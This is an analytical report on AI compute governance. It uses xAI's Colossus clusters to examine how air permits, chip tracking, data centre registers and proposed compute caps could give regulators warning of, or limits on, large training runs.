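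SpaceX's experience suggests that linking data centres is still difficult. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the company had problems with communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus to its other data centres. The mix of chips may also cause trouble within Colossus, since fast chips often have to wait for slow ones. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* suggests this was a key reason for the lease. Its headline also claims that Colossus couldn't be used to train Grok, which seems inconsistent with the article's description of it as Grok's original cluster. Still, the largest practical training run at Colossus may be much smaller than its 276,000 H100-equivalents imply.

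Whether splitting a cluster between sites keeps it under a legal threshold depends on how the rule defines a cluster. The 2023 US order applied its threshold to each data centre separately, so two sites with 50,000 H100s each would both have fallen about 1% short, even on the stricter 8-bit reading, although together they would have matched the original Colossus. The Commerce Department's later proposal would have counted them as one cluster if the link between them was fast enough, but training methods that need little communication could work over a slower link.

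The EU and state thresholds avoid this problem because they count all of a model's training compute, wherever it is used. But an authority checking the total would need records from every site, and at rented sites those records may belong to several companies.

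## How much lead time did permits give regulators in Memphis?

Mississippi regulators had seven days' notice before the first gas turbines arrived to power Colossus 2. In July 2025, xAI told the state that it planned to install them, and the state replied four days later that they needed no permit. At the original Colossus, xAI was still running turbines without a permit 328 days after training began on the first chips.

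The US Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large source of air pollution. None of the AI rules described earlier requires permission to build a cluster, so air permits are the closest available test of whether an approval rule could keep up with a fast builder.

### What the law requires

The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the US civil rights organisation's lawsuit against xAI, sets out the main permit rules. Nobody may start building a facility that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year without a federal permit. The applicant must use modelling to show that the plant won't cause local air pollution to exceed federal standards, and the permit limits emissions to what the best available controls can achieve. Mississippi issues these permits itself under a plan approved by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If regulators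 don't act against a violation, private citizens can sue, in most cases after giving 60 days' notice.

xAI came under these rules because it ran gas turbines for both clusters instead of waiting for the grid. The turbines needed air permits unless an exemption applied.

### The turbines at the original Colossus

The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, began watching the site in summer 2024, according to the Croatian magazine Bug's *Južnjački aktivisti protiv xAI-ja, budućeg najvećeg AI podatkovnog centra na svijetu*. Its aerial photographs from March 2025 showed 35 turbines, and thermal images in April showed nearly all of them giving off heat. By then, xAI had doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips. A flight on 15 June showed 26 turbines, three of them new, with almost the same total output as before, according to BOOM's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued For Operating Gas Turbines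 Without Permits*. That month, the law center gave notice that the NAACP intended to sue.

The case never reached court. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI removed 20 turbines and obtained a local permit for the remaining 15. The Shelby County permit requires a type of equipment often designed to remove more than 90% of nitrogen oxides, the main pollutant in the dispute. The law changed how xAI ran the site, but only after the company had built and doubled the cluster.

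### The turbines at Southaven

For Colossus 2, xAI put nearly all its turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the data centre and just across the state line from Memphis. This put them under a different regulator, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality. The dates below come mainly from the complaint and the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which draw on emails between the department and xAI's consultants. The date Colossus 2 began operating is Epoch AI's estimate.

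| Date | Event | Days from first turbine | Turbines at Southaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | xAI tells the state its plans | 7 before | None |
| 29 July 2025 | State replies that the turbines need no permit | 3 before | None |
| 1 August 2025 | First turbines arrive | 0 | 3 |
| 19 October 2025 | Colossus 2 begins operating | 79 after | 18 |
| 15 January 2026 | EPA publishes a rule on turbines | 167 after | 27 |
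| 11 March 2026 | State permits 41 permanent turbines | 222 after | 27 |
| 14 April 2026 | NAACP sues | 256 after | 33 |
| 14 July 2026 | Reuters reports 59 turbines without federal permits | 347 after | At least 57 |
| 30 October 2026 | Federal judge rules that the turbines are not mobile | 455 after | 69 in July |

The state knew a fair amount about the project's size. By 10 September 2025, 39 days before Colossus 2 began operating, the consultants had told it to expect 18 turbines with a combined output of 400.5 megawatts. That is well above the 239 megawatts of IT power that Epoch AI estimates for the first phase.

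The public knew much less. Reuters found the 59 turbines, about double the number xAI had publicly acknowledged, by requesting the state's emails. Two were at a site Reuters couldn't locate. *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that Mississippi regulators had counted 69 turbines at Southaven by July, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. On either count, the number of turbines grew by more than 70% in the three months after the NAACP sued.

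xAI did seek a permit for the permanent plant that will replace these turbines. It applied on 22 August 2025 and received the permit 201 days later. That was quick, since Reuters notes that the full review and public comment for a federal air permit can take years. The state held one public hearing and approved the plant three weeks afterwards. NAACP (2026) objected that the hearing took place on an election day, nearly three hours from the affected neighbourhoods.

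Even this quick approval took longer than the 122 days xAI claims it took to build the original Colossus, and it came 143 days after Colossus 2 began operating. If xAI had waited for the permit before generating any power, the wait would have determined the entire project's schedule.

The temporary turbines are also staying longer than planned. Under an agreement with the state, the company was to start removing them in August 2026 and finish in July 2027, nearly two years after the first arrived, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (2026). The state's exemption covered stays of up to 12 months. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the state has since given some turbines five more months because the permanent ones are late.

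### The case for and against the exemption

xAI's main defence is that the turbines are mobile. Mississippi's air rules exempt "mobile sources" without defining them. Each turbine sits on a flatbed trailer, and xAI intended to keep each one on site for less than a year. The company asked the responsible regulator before installing anything, and the regulator agreed in writing that it needed no permit. Mississippi still maintains that the turbines comply with its rules. The company says its data show that local air meets or exceeds federal standards.

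xAI also argues that the NAACP has no standing to sue and that citizen suits are unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce federal law, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. In June 2026 the US Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and to dismiss it. The department said that permitting was Mississippi's job and that the state had decided no permit was necessary. Along with Mississippi, it argued that citizens can't use the courts to undermine this division of labour between state and federal authorities, as Miller (2026), in *DOJ, Mississippi recast xAI pollution suit as fight over citizen enforcement*, reports. It also said that shutting off the power would harm national security, because the military uses xAI's Grok models in its operations.

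The NAACP's answer to the main defence starts with the turbines' size and installation. One of the smaller models is nearly 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds. The turbines stand on concrete pads, and pipes and cables connect them to gas, water and the data centre. Federal regulations limit "mobile source" to vehicles and certain movable engines, and they exclude engines subject to the EPA's performance standards for new stationary sources, which apply to these turbines. The NAACP adds that the Clean Air Act has no exemption for temporary plants. Mississippi's own rules describe a permit for temporary facilities, which suggests that such facilities need one. The NAACP estimates that 33 turbines could emit about 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, ten times the federal threshold.

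The EPA's January 2026 rule supported the NAACP on the central point. It treats a turbine as stationary even if it is mounted on a vehicle for portability, and the agency said that even temporary turbines need permits if their emissions exceed the thresholds. But the EPA didn't stop xAI. Earthjustice, one of the NAACP's law firms in the case, reports in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that drone footage showed turbines running at Southaven nearly two weeks later. *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the EPA's administrator backed the motion to dismiss the lawsuit in July. The agency also told Reuters that it was considering more flexible rules for portable units.

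The NAACP has won the main rulings so far. On 19 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown let the federal government join the case but refused to let it end the suit. She wrote that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the Act. She also said she did not consider the national security concerns relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. On 30 October she rejected xAI's own motion, holding that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She accepted that Mississippi had told xAI the turbines were exempt, but said the court didn't have to follow the state's interpretation, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026).

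Neither ruling shuts down a turbine or decides whether xAI is liable. The NAACP had asked for an injunction, an order to stop, on 6 May. That request had been pending for 177 days when the judge ruled on 30 October, again longer than xAI says it took to build Colossus. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reports that on 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal.

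### Why enforcement took so long

Late information, disputed legal authority and unwillingness to stop the project could each explain the delay, and each would call for a different remedy.

Late information explains part of the delay at the original Colossus, where the NAACP's lawyers had no count of the turbines until eight months after training began. It explains very little at Southaven. A week is far too short to review a power plant, but under an approval rule, a company that applies a week before it wants to build has to wait. xAI didn't have to wait because the state exempted the turbines. A reporting rule doesn't make the company wait, so a notice that arrives a week before a cluster starts gives the authority only a week to respond.

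The dispute over legal authority lasted much longer. The EPA published its reading of the law 167 days after the first turbine, and a court ruled on the meaning of "mobile" after 455 days. Appeals could add many more days. The state regulator supported xAI's reading throughout, so the company was not simply ignoring a clear rule.

Unwillingness to act is harder to measure, because officials who doubt their authority and officials who like the project may act the same way. Mississippi had reasons to like the project. Governor Tate Reeves cited about $20 billion of xAI investment when he urged the court to protect "vital state and national interests". The federal government was xAI's customer as well as its regulator, since the Pentagon had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

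The evidence that regulators were unwilling to act is much stronger after January 2026. By then, the EPA had said that such turbines need permits, and Mississippi's plan is enforceable under federal law, so a regulator that wanted to stop the turbines could have tried. Instead, the federal government worked to end the only lawsuit aimed at stopping them. Earlier notice or better satellite images would not have changed that.

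### What waiting costs a builder

Delay is expensive enough that a company may rationally risk a penalty to avoid it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, models a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre in the United States. Each year of delay costs about $550 million over the site's life, or 5.5% of its value. Three months cost about $178 million. Doubling the electricity price would cost $441 million, less than a year's delay, so an owner should be willing to pay at least twice the normal price for power that arrives a year sooner.

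The paper puts the time from project approval to running chips at about 24 months for a large US data centre, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany, excluding early planning and land permits. Grid connections take roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more in the rest of the UK. Buying turbines instead can also be slow. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge report of waits beyond five years for some large models. xAI avoided much of this delay by using portable units, which it could install within weeks.

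The fines are small compared with these sums. The maximum penalty in the NAACP's complaint is $124,426 per day of violation, or about $45 million a year. That is about a twelfth of what a year's delay would cost the model data centre, and the first phase of Colossus 2 was more than twice that size. A court can find several violations at once, but it would need to find about 12 for the fines to match the model data centre's cost of delay.

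Phillips-Robins and his co-authors acknowledge that the Carnegie estimate is uncertain because it relies mainly on public data and many contestable assumptions. It assumes nearly $200 million in monthly revenue for 100 megawatts, about twice what the energy-data firm Cleanview estimates in Gaffney's article. Even if the true cost of delay were half as large, it would be about six times the maximum fine for a single violation. The court had not ordered a shutdown, which would matter far more to xAI than any plausible penalty.

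### What carries over to AI oversight

An approval rule for clusters would probably face the same dispute over definitions. Mississippi never defined "mobile", and the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cluster reporting did not specify which number format to use when measuring a cluster's speed. A company that could gain months by interpreting such a gap in its favour would have a strong incentive to do so. It would be much better to settle the wording in advance than to dispute it for 455 days while the cluster runs.

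Southaven also shows how a project can come under a different authority by moving a mile. The plant burns gas in Mississippi and sends the electricity to Tennessee, where nearby residents have no say in Mississippi's permits. Whatever xAI's reasons for choosing the site, differing state rules on clusters would make similar choices attractive. A national rule would remove that problem, though the federal government's conduct in this case is not encouraging.

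The conflict of interest could well be sharper for AI regulation. In the air-quality case, the Pentagon's chief AI officer told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models capable of supporting national security work. That argument concerned a side effect of losing electrical power. An AI regulator that wanted to pause a training run would be asking the same government to give up, at least temporarily, what it was buying.

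Because delay is expensive for developers, governments can offer faster approval in return for meeting conditions. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors suggest faster reviews for data centres that meet conditions such as using clean energy or investing in the grid. Advance notice of large training runs could be another condition. It would cost a developer little compared with the $178 million that three months are worth to a 100-megawatt site. This works only if the government can speed up approval and the developer can't get the same speed by using trailer-mounted turbines.

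Air permits are a poor substitute for a rule about AI. Regulators designed them to limit pollution, and a power plant's permit includes no information about which chips the plant will power or what those chips will train. A cluster that got all its power from the grid would need no permit for turbines like these. The emails from Southaven contained a good estimate of how much electricity Colossus 2 would have, but the officials reading them had no reason to ask what that meant for AI.

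Late enforcement is also much more useful against pollution than against a training run. Removing a turbine after a year still protects the neighbours from further exhaust, so Shelby County could still make xAI clean up its turbines after almost a year without a permit. But the 200,000 chips at the original Colossus could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in 15 days, and a finished training run leaves a file that is easy to copy, so an order to stop a run would have been useless after that long.

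## Would tracking chips and registering data centres give earlier warning?

Chip orders could probably have revealed Colossus a few weeks, and perhaps several months, before the new road beside the factory did. But no US rule required anyone to report such orders, and the chip-tracking measures now before Congress cover only chips sent abroad, so they would not apply to a buyer in Tennessee.

The argument for tracking chips is that a developer may find an empty factory within weeks but usually has to wait for hardware. Whether this helps an overseer depends on how long each stage of production takes and when someone can link the chips to a particular buyer.

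### From wafer to working chip

An Nvidia AI chip begins as a silicon wafer at TSMC, which prints the circuits using ASML's machines. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the next stages also depend on a few companies. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the processor with data, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. A server assembler then builds the packaged chips into racks. The times given below for the first three stages are common rules of thumb and exclude any wait for factory capacity.

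| Stage | Typical time | What an overseer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer production | About three months | How many chips will exist |
| Packaging with memory, and testing | Several weeks | How many chips work |
| Server assembly | A few weeks | Which company is due to receive them |
| Delivery to operation | Five weeks to three months at one large cloud company | Where the chips are |

Together, these stages take four or five months before a rack leaves the assembler. The first racks reached Memphis around 3 July 2024, so TSMC had probably started making their wafers by February or early March, before xAI began work on the building. An inspector at TSMC could have counted the H100 wafers, but only an order or an allocation shows which customer will get the finished chips.

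The last row of the table comes from CoreWeave, the largest "neocloud", a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. In early 2025, CoreWeave took about three months to start earning money from the chips it bought. Epoch AI assumes that this fell to about five weeks by the end of the year, partly because idle chips are so expensive that companies time their purchases to arrive when the power is ready. If others do the same, delivery records will give less notice, though orders will still come earlier than deliveries.

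### When did xAI order its chips?

xAI hasn't published the date, but waiting times at other companies suggest a range. In February 2024, analysts at UBS put the wait for H100s at three to four months, down from eight to 11 months late the previous year. Counting back from 3 July gives an order in March or at the start of April. CoreWeave waited longer for its first H100s. According to Epoch AI, it ordered $100 million worth in summer 2022 and offered them to customers in the first quarter of 2023, four to nine months later. The same interval at Memphis would put the order between October 2023 and March 2024.

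An Nvidia memo from December 2023, reported by CNBC in June 2024, described a swap in which Musk redirected 12,000 H100s from Tesla to his social media company X, while Tesla would get chips that X had on order for January and June. The memo shows that Musk's companies had large orders in place by the end of 2023, and that chips can change destination after the sale. A register that listed Tesla as the buyer would have been wrong until it was updated. The report doesn't establish that any of these chips went to Memphis.

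By UBS's figures, the chip order would have come 152 to 183 days before all 100,000 chips were running, compared with 131 days for the road. This supports the claim that the chip order comes before the building, though at the short end of the range the order comes only three weeks before the road.

An order also shows the project's size. The research firm Omdia estimated that Oracle bought 125,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, in all of 2024. An order for 100,000 from a company about a year old would have been hard to miss in a list of customers. An order from Microsoft, which bought 485,000 that year for many sites, is much harder to interpret, because another 100,000 could have been for one huge cluster or ten ordinary ones.

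### Who owns the world's chips?

Outsiders can already trace most AI chips to an owner, though usually after delivery. In a July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, because Epoch's figures in that unit add up to the same total. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. CoreWeave's 0.85 million and xAI's 0.55 million bring that to 15.7 million.

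The other 4.5 million are not necessarily hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten divide them into 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million with other owners. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the Chinese category covers companies based in China, not the government. Epoch has no full breakdown of the "other" category, which includes dozens of neoclouds, national computing projects outside the United States, and companies such as Tesla, which told investors it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training.

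Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search, which gives a rough upper limit for the largest hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, because it is nearly the size of the world's largest known site in November 2026, which had about 1.1 million.

Smuggling accounts for part of the uncertainty. Epoch AI separately estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute were smuggled into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. It assumes none of this compute came from chips attributed to the hyperscalers (the five giants above), CoreWeave or xAI. If all of the smuggled compute came from the "other" category, it would make up 9% to 48% of that category.

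Data on who owns a chip doesn't show where it is or what it is being used for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds estimates of how much compute five leading developers use, but only for each company as a whole.

The ownership data would have been particularly unhelpful for anticipating Colossus. Epoch usually starts from sales, which Nvidia records when it delivers to its first customer, often a server assembler. For xAI, however, Epoch infers the number of chips from the capacity already running at the company's sites, so its count comes from Colossus itself.

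### Locating a chip by timing a signal

Several current proposals would check where chips are after delivery. In the most developed method, a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the reply takes sets an upper limit on the chip's distance:

Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

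Suppose a server in Singapore queries a chip and receives a reply 10 milliseconds later. Light covers about 3,000 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to travel both ways, so the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower, so the true limit is nearer 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without moving the chip's secret identity key to a machine nearer the server.

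*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a system for verifying chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It is harder to fool than GPS, but much less precise. It could show that a chip is in the right region, but not whether it is in Colossus or another data centre elsewhere in Memphis. To tell them apart, the authority would need inspections or a registry of each chip's intended address.

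The method also gives little early warning. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that it provides little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A chip has to be switched on and connected before it can respond. At Memphis, the earliest responses would have come after the first rack arrived, less than three weeks before training began.

### What US law requires

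Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification within 180 days (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). An amended text from June 2026, published by the House Rules Committee, gives the Commerce Department a year.

The amended bill also allows more methods. A March 2026 committee version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would accept periodic audits or inventories as well as signals from the chips. Commerce could choose whether to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman, who isn't a lawyer, objects that companies could move chips before a predictable inspection.

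Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package. The bill isn't law yet, and even if it passes that month, Commerce could take until December 2027 to impose the main requirement.

Export licences are the other main source of chip records. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but Commerce announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026. Commerce's export-control bureau, BIS, put a replacement into force the same day, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

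The new rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt from these added requirements, but the exporter must report the shipment. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

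The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format used. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so about 760 of them reach the limit. Because the score is about the same in both formats, the limit avoids the ambiguity over number formats in the 2024 proposal for cluster reporting. The rule also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which makes it harder to avoid by splitting a cluster between sites.

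Neither the bill nor the rule would require a report when a US company buys chips for a site in the United States.

### Objections to tracking

The chip industry's main objection has been feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this. But Eastland reports that the company has since announced it will require neocloud customers outside the United States to use software that can track processors for government audits, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is outright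 infeasible.

Cost is more debatable. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial", which seems less optimistic than the earlier $1 million estimate. The study favours a central system of timed signals, with inspectors following up suspicious results. It also warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

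Chip tracking raises separate security and privacy concerns. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could give attackers a new way into the chips. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside an approved area. That answers the fear of remote shutdown, but badly written tracking software could still have flaws. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that timed signals reveal neither an exact address nor the data a chip is processing, so the privacy objection is weaker for them.

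Tampering and resale are harder to deal with. A smuggler can disconnect a chip, which may look like an ordinary fault. The committee text would require companies to report failed checks and signs of tampering, after reasonable time for repairs. Resale makes it unclear who has to report. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips reaching China through universities and through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands.

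Chips already sold are another gap, since the bill's duty applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad. A software update could add timed signals to many existing chips, but their owners would have to install it. Under the new export rule, however, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can require a licence if the operator starts using them for restricted customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

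### Registers of data centres

Governments could also ask operators about their data centres instead of their chips. The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report to a European database every year. The original Colossus, at 139 megawatts, was 278 times that threshold. But operators report by 15 May on the previous calendar year, so a cluster that opened in September 2024 would not have had to report until 255 days later. That schedule is reasonable for the database's purpose, which is to improve energy efficiency.

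US energy surveys are even less suitable. Every few years, the Energy Information Administration surveys a sample of commercial buildings above 1,000 square feet to describe the building stock, so the survey doesn't provide a list of data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten still relied on the 2018 edition for their estimates in 2026. The survey can show how many buildings use a type of cooling equipment, which helps an analyst decide whether a site looks unusual.

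China's industry ministry publishes national totals for computing capacity. Officials may have more detail than they release, but outsiders can't identify an individual new cluster from a national total.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose both their AI chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two could expose chips that had arrived but weren't running, or power use too high for the declared chips. How much warning this gives will depend on whether operators have to report before chips arrive or months afterwards.

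### What each tool would have shown in 2024

The table imagines that each tool existed in 2024 in its present or proposed form.

| Tool | Earliest sign of Colossus | Before July 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of large chip orders, including domestic ones | By early April 2024, on the UBS waiting times | Probably |
| Registry updated when chips reach the assembler | Late April to mid-June for the first batch, if the lag was like CoreWeave's | Possibly, but without the full size |
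| Nvidia's public sales figures | 28 August 2024, without naming xAI | No |
| Timed location checks | After the first rack arrived, around 3 July | No |
| Chip Security Act and current export controls | None, because xAI was a domestic buyer | No |
| EU-style energy register | 15 May 2025 | No |

A duty to report large domestic chip orders is the only tool that would probably have given earlier warning, and no US law imposes one. The burden would be fairly light because so few companies sell the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hopper chips in 2024, enough for at most 53 orders of 50,500, the number of H100s that reaches the old US cluster threshold on the 8-bit reading. Nvidia often sells through assemblers, so the report would have to name the final customer. The authority would also have to add up smaller orders from the same buyer. Nvidia already has some of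 this information, because it estimates for investors what share of its sales ends up with the largest cloud companies.

Order reports would still miss a developer that rents a finished cluster, as Anthropic did with Colossus in 2026.

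## Could a cap on compute hold if clusters take months to build?

A cap on compute could probably hold against a cluster that takes four months to build, if an overseer found the site about halfway through construction and acted within three months. It would be much harder to enforce against a cluster that already exists, because its owner can start a forbidden training run without building anything.

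Most of the rules discussed so far only require companies to report large runs or clusters to an authority. A cap forbids runs or clusters above a certain size, so an overseer has to stop a violator before the run finishes.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time an actor needs, from the decision to break a limit, to complete a training run the limit forbids. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and its stock of enriched uranium in order to lengthen that time from two or three months to at least a year. Iran could still have broken the deal, but other countries would have had longer to respond.

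AI chips resemble centrifuges in that inspectors can count them, they have peaceful uses, and an actor with fewer of them needs longer to break out.

The comparison with uranium fails in other ways. Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much uranium a bomb takes, but nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount. A country with enough uranium still has to build a weapon, while a trained model is ready to use or copy as soon as the training run ends.

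People may also differ in how much failure they would accept. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is still in force. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so the agreement they propose must not fail even once. People who think the danger is smaller could accept a cap that sometimes fails.

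### How long an overseer would have

A cap holds if the overseer is faster than the violator:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < construction still to do + length of the forbidden run

Both sides start on the day the actor decides to break the cap. The illustrative examples below assume a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, and the 122-day build time xAI claims for Colossus.

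*An actor with no chips* has to get them first. Based on early 2024 waiting times, xAI would have ordered its chips 152 to 183 days before the full cluster was running. Adding 29 days for the run gives a breakout time of 181 to 212 days, assuming someone is willing to sell the actor chips. If a cap came with effective chip controls, the actor would have to smuggle chips or make them, which could take far longer.

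*An actor with chips and an empty building* needs 122 days to build the cluster and 29 days to train, or 151 days in total. An overseer that detects the project on day 60 would have 91 days left to decide and act. Detection on day 60 is plausible for a project like Colossus, which xAI announced at most 58 days after work probably began. A secret project would not be announced, so detecting it could take longer.

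An actor whose chips are already installed needs only the 29 days of the run, so an overseer who noticed on day 10 would have 19 days left before it ended.

| Starting point | Breakout time with a 122-day build | Breakout time with a 24-month build |
|---|---|---|
| No chips, but a willing seller | 181–212 days | About 759 days |
| Chips and an empty building | 151 days | About 759 days |
| 100,000 H100s already running | 29 days | 29 days |
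| 1.1 million H100-equivalents already running (Colossus 2) | 2.7 days | 2.7 days |

For the empty building, fast construction shortens the time an overseer has to act by about 600 days. That is a big loss, but the remaining 91 days are still enough for a government that has prepared. Construction speed makes no difference for the running clusters. An overseer would have to notice a run at Colossus 2, agree on a response and carry it out within about three days.

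Renting chips is almost as fast as already having them. Anthropic could have completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP about 37 days after announcing its lease of Colossus.

Construction speed matters mainly before a cap takes effect. The faster companies build, the more clusters will already be running when governments agree on a limit. If governments imposed a cap now, they would have to deal with Colossus 2 and the other large sites immediately.

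### What the main proposals would forbid

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them set numerical limits. One is Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, and the other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and co-authors, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and co-authors, and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The last column of the table shows how quickly the original Colossus could have reached each limit, under the same assumptions as before.

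| Proposal | Forbidden training run | Run that needs a licence or monitoring | Forbidden cluster speed | Time for 100,000 H100s to reach the forbidden run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None, but inspectors monitor clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and co-authors | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given | 2.9 days |
| Miotti and co-authors | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 293 days |
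| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 293 days |

Miotti and Aguirre allow much larger runs than Scher and colleagues do, but they also limit the cluster's speed, which directly addresses the problem of installed chips. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at Aguirre's speed limit would take about 289 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and one at Miotti's limit would take almost eight years. The overseer would therefore have plenty of time if the owner complied with the speed limit until the day of breaking out.

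Large clusters already far exceed these limits. Colossus 2 runs at about 22 times the speed Aguirre would allow, and 220 times the speed Miotti would, if the limits refer to 8-bit arithmetic. Its owner would have to remove most of the chips or split them into separate clusters. Splitting would help only if reconnecting the clusters were slow or easy to notice. If an operator could restore the old network in a week, the speed limit would add only a week to the breakout time.

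The proposals also differ in how they would catch violations. In Koopmanschap and Barten's classification, Miotti and co-authors rely on on-site inspectors, licences for developers, approval before training, identity checks by companies that rent out compute, and satellite and aerial surveillance. Aguirre also wants licences and approval, along with cryptographic proof of what a training run did. Both proposals include switches that can disable chips remotely. But Koopmanschap and Barten list no measure in Aguirre's proposal for finding hidden data centres, so it looks stronger against known clusters than against secret ones.

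### How the strictest draft would work

Scher and colleagues have written a full treaty text, so its deadlines can be compared with how quickly Colossus was built. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Before a supervised run, the developer would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of total compute. Inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing.

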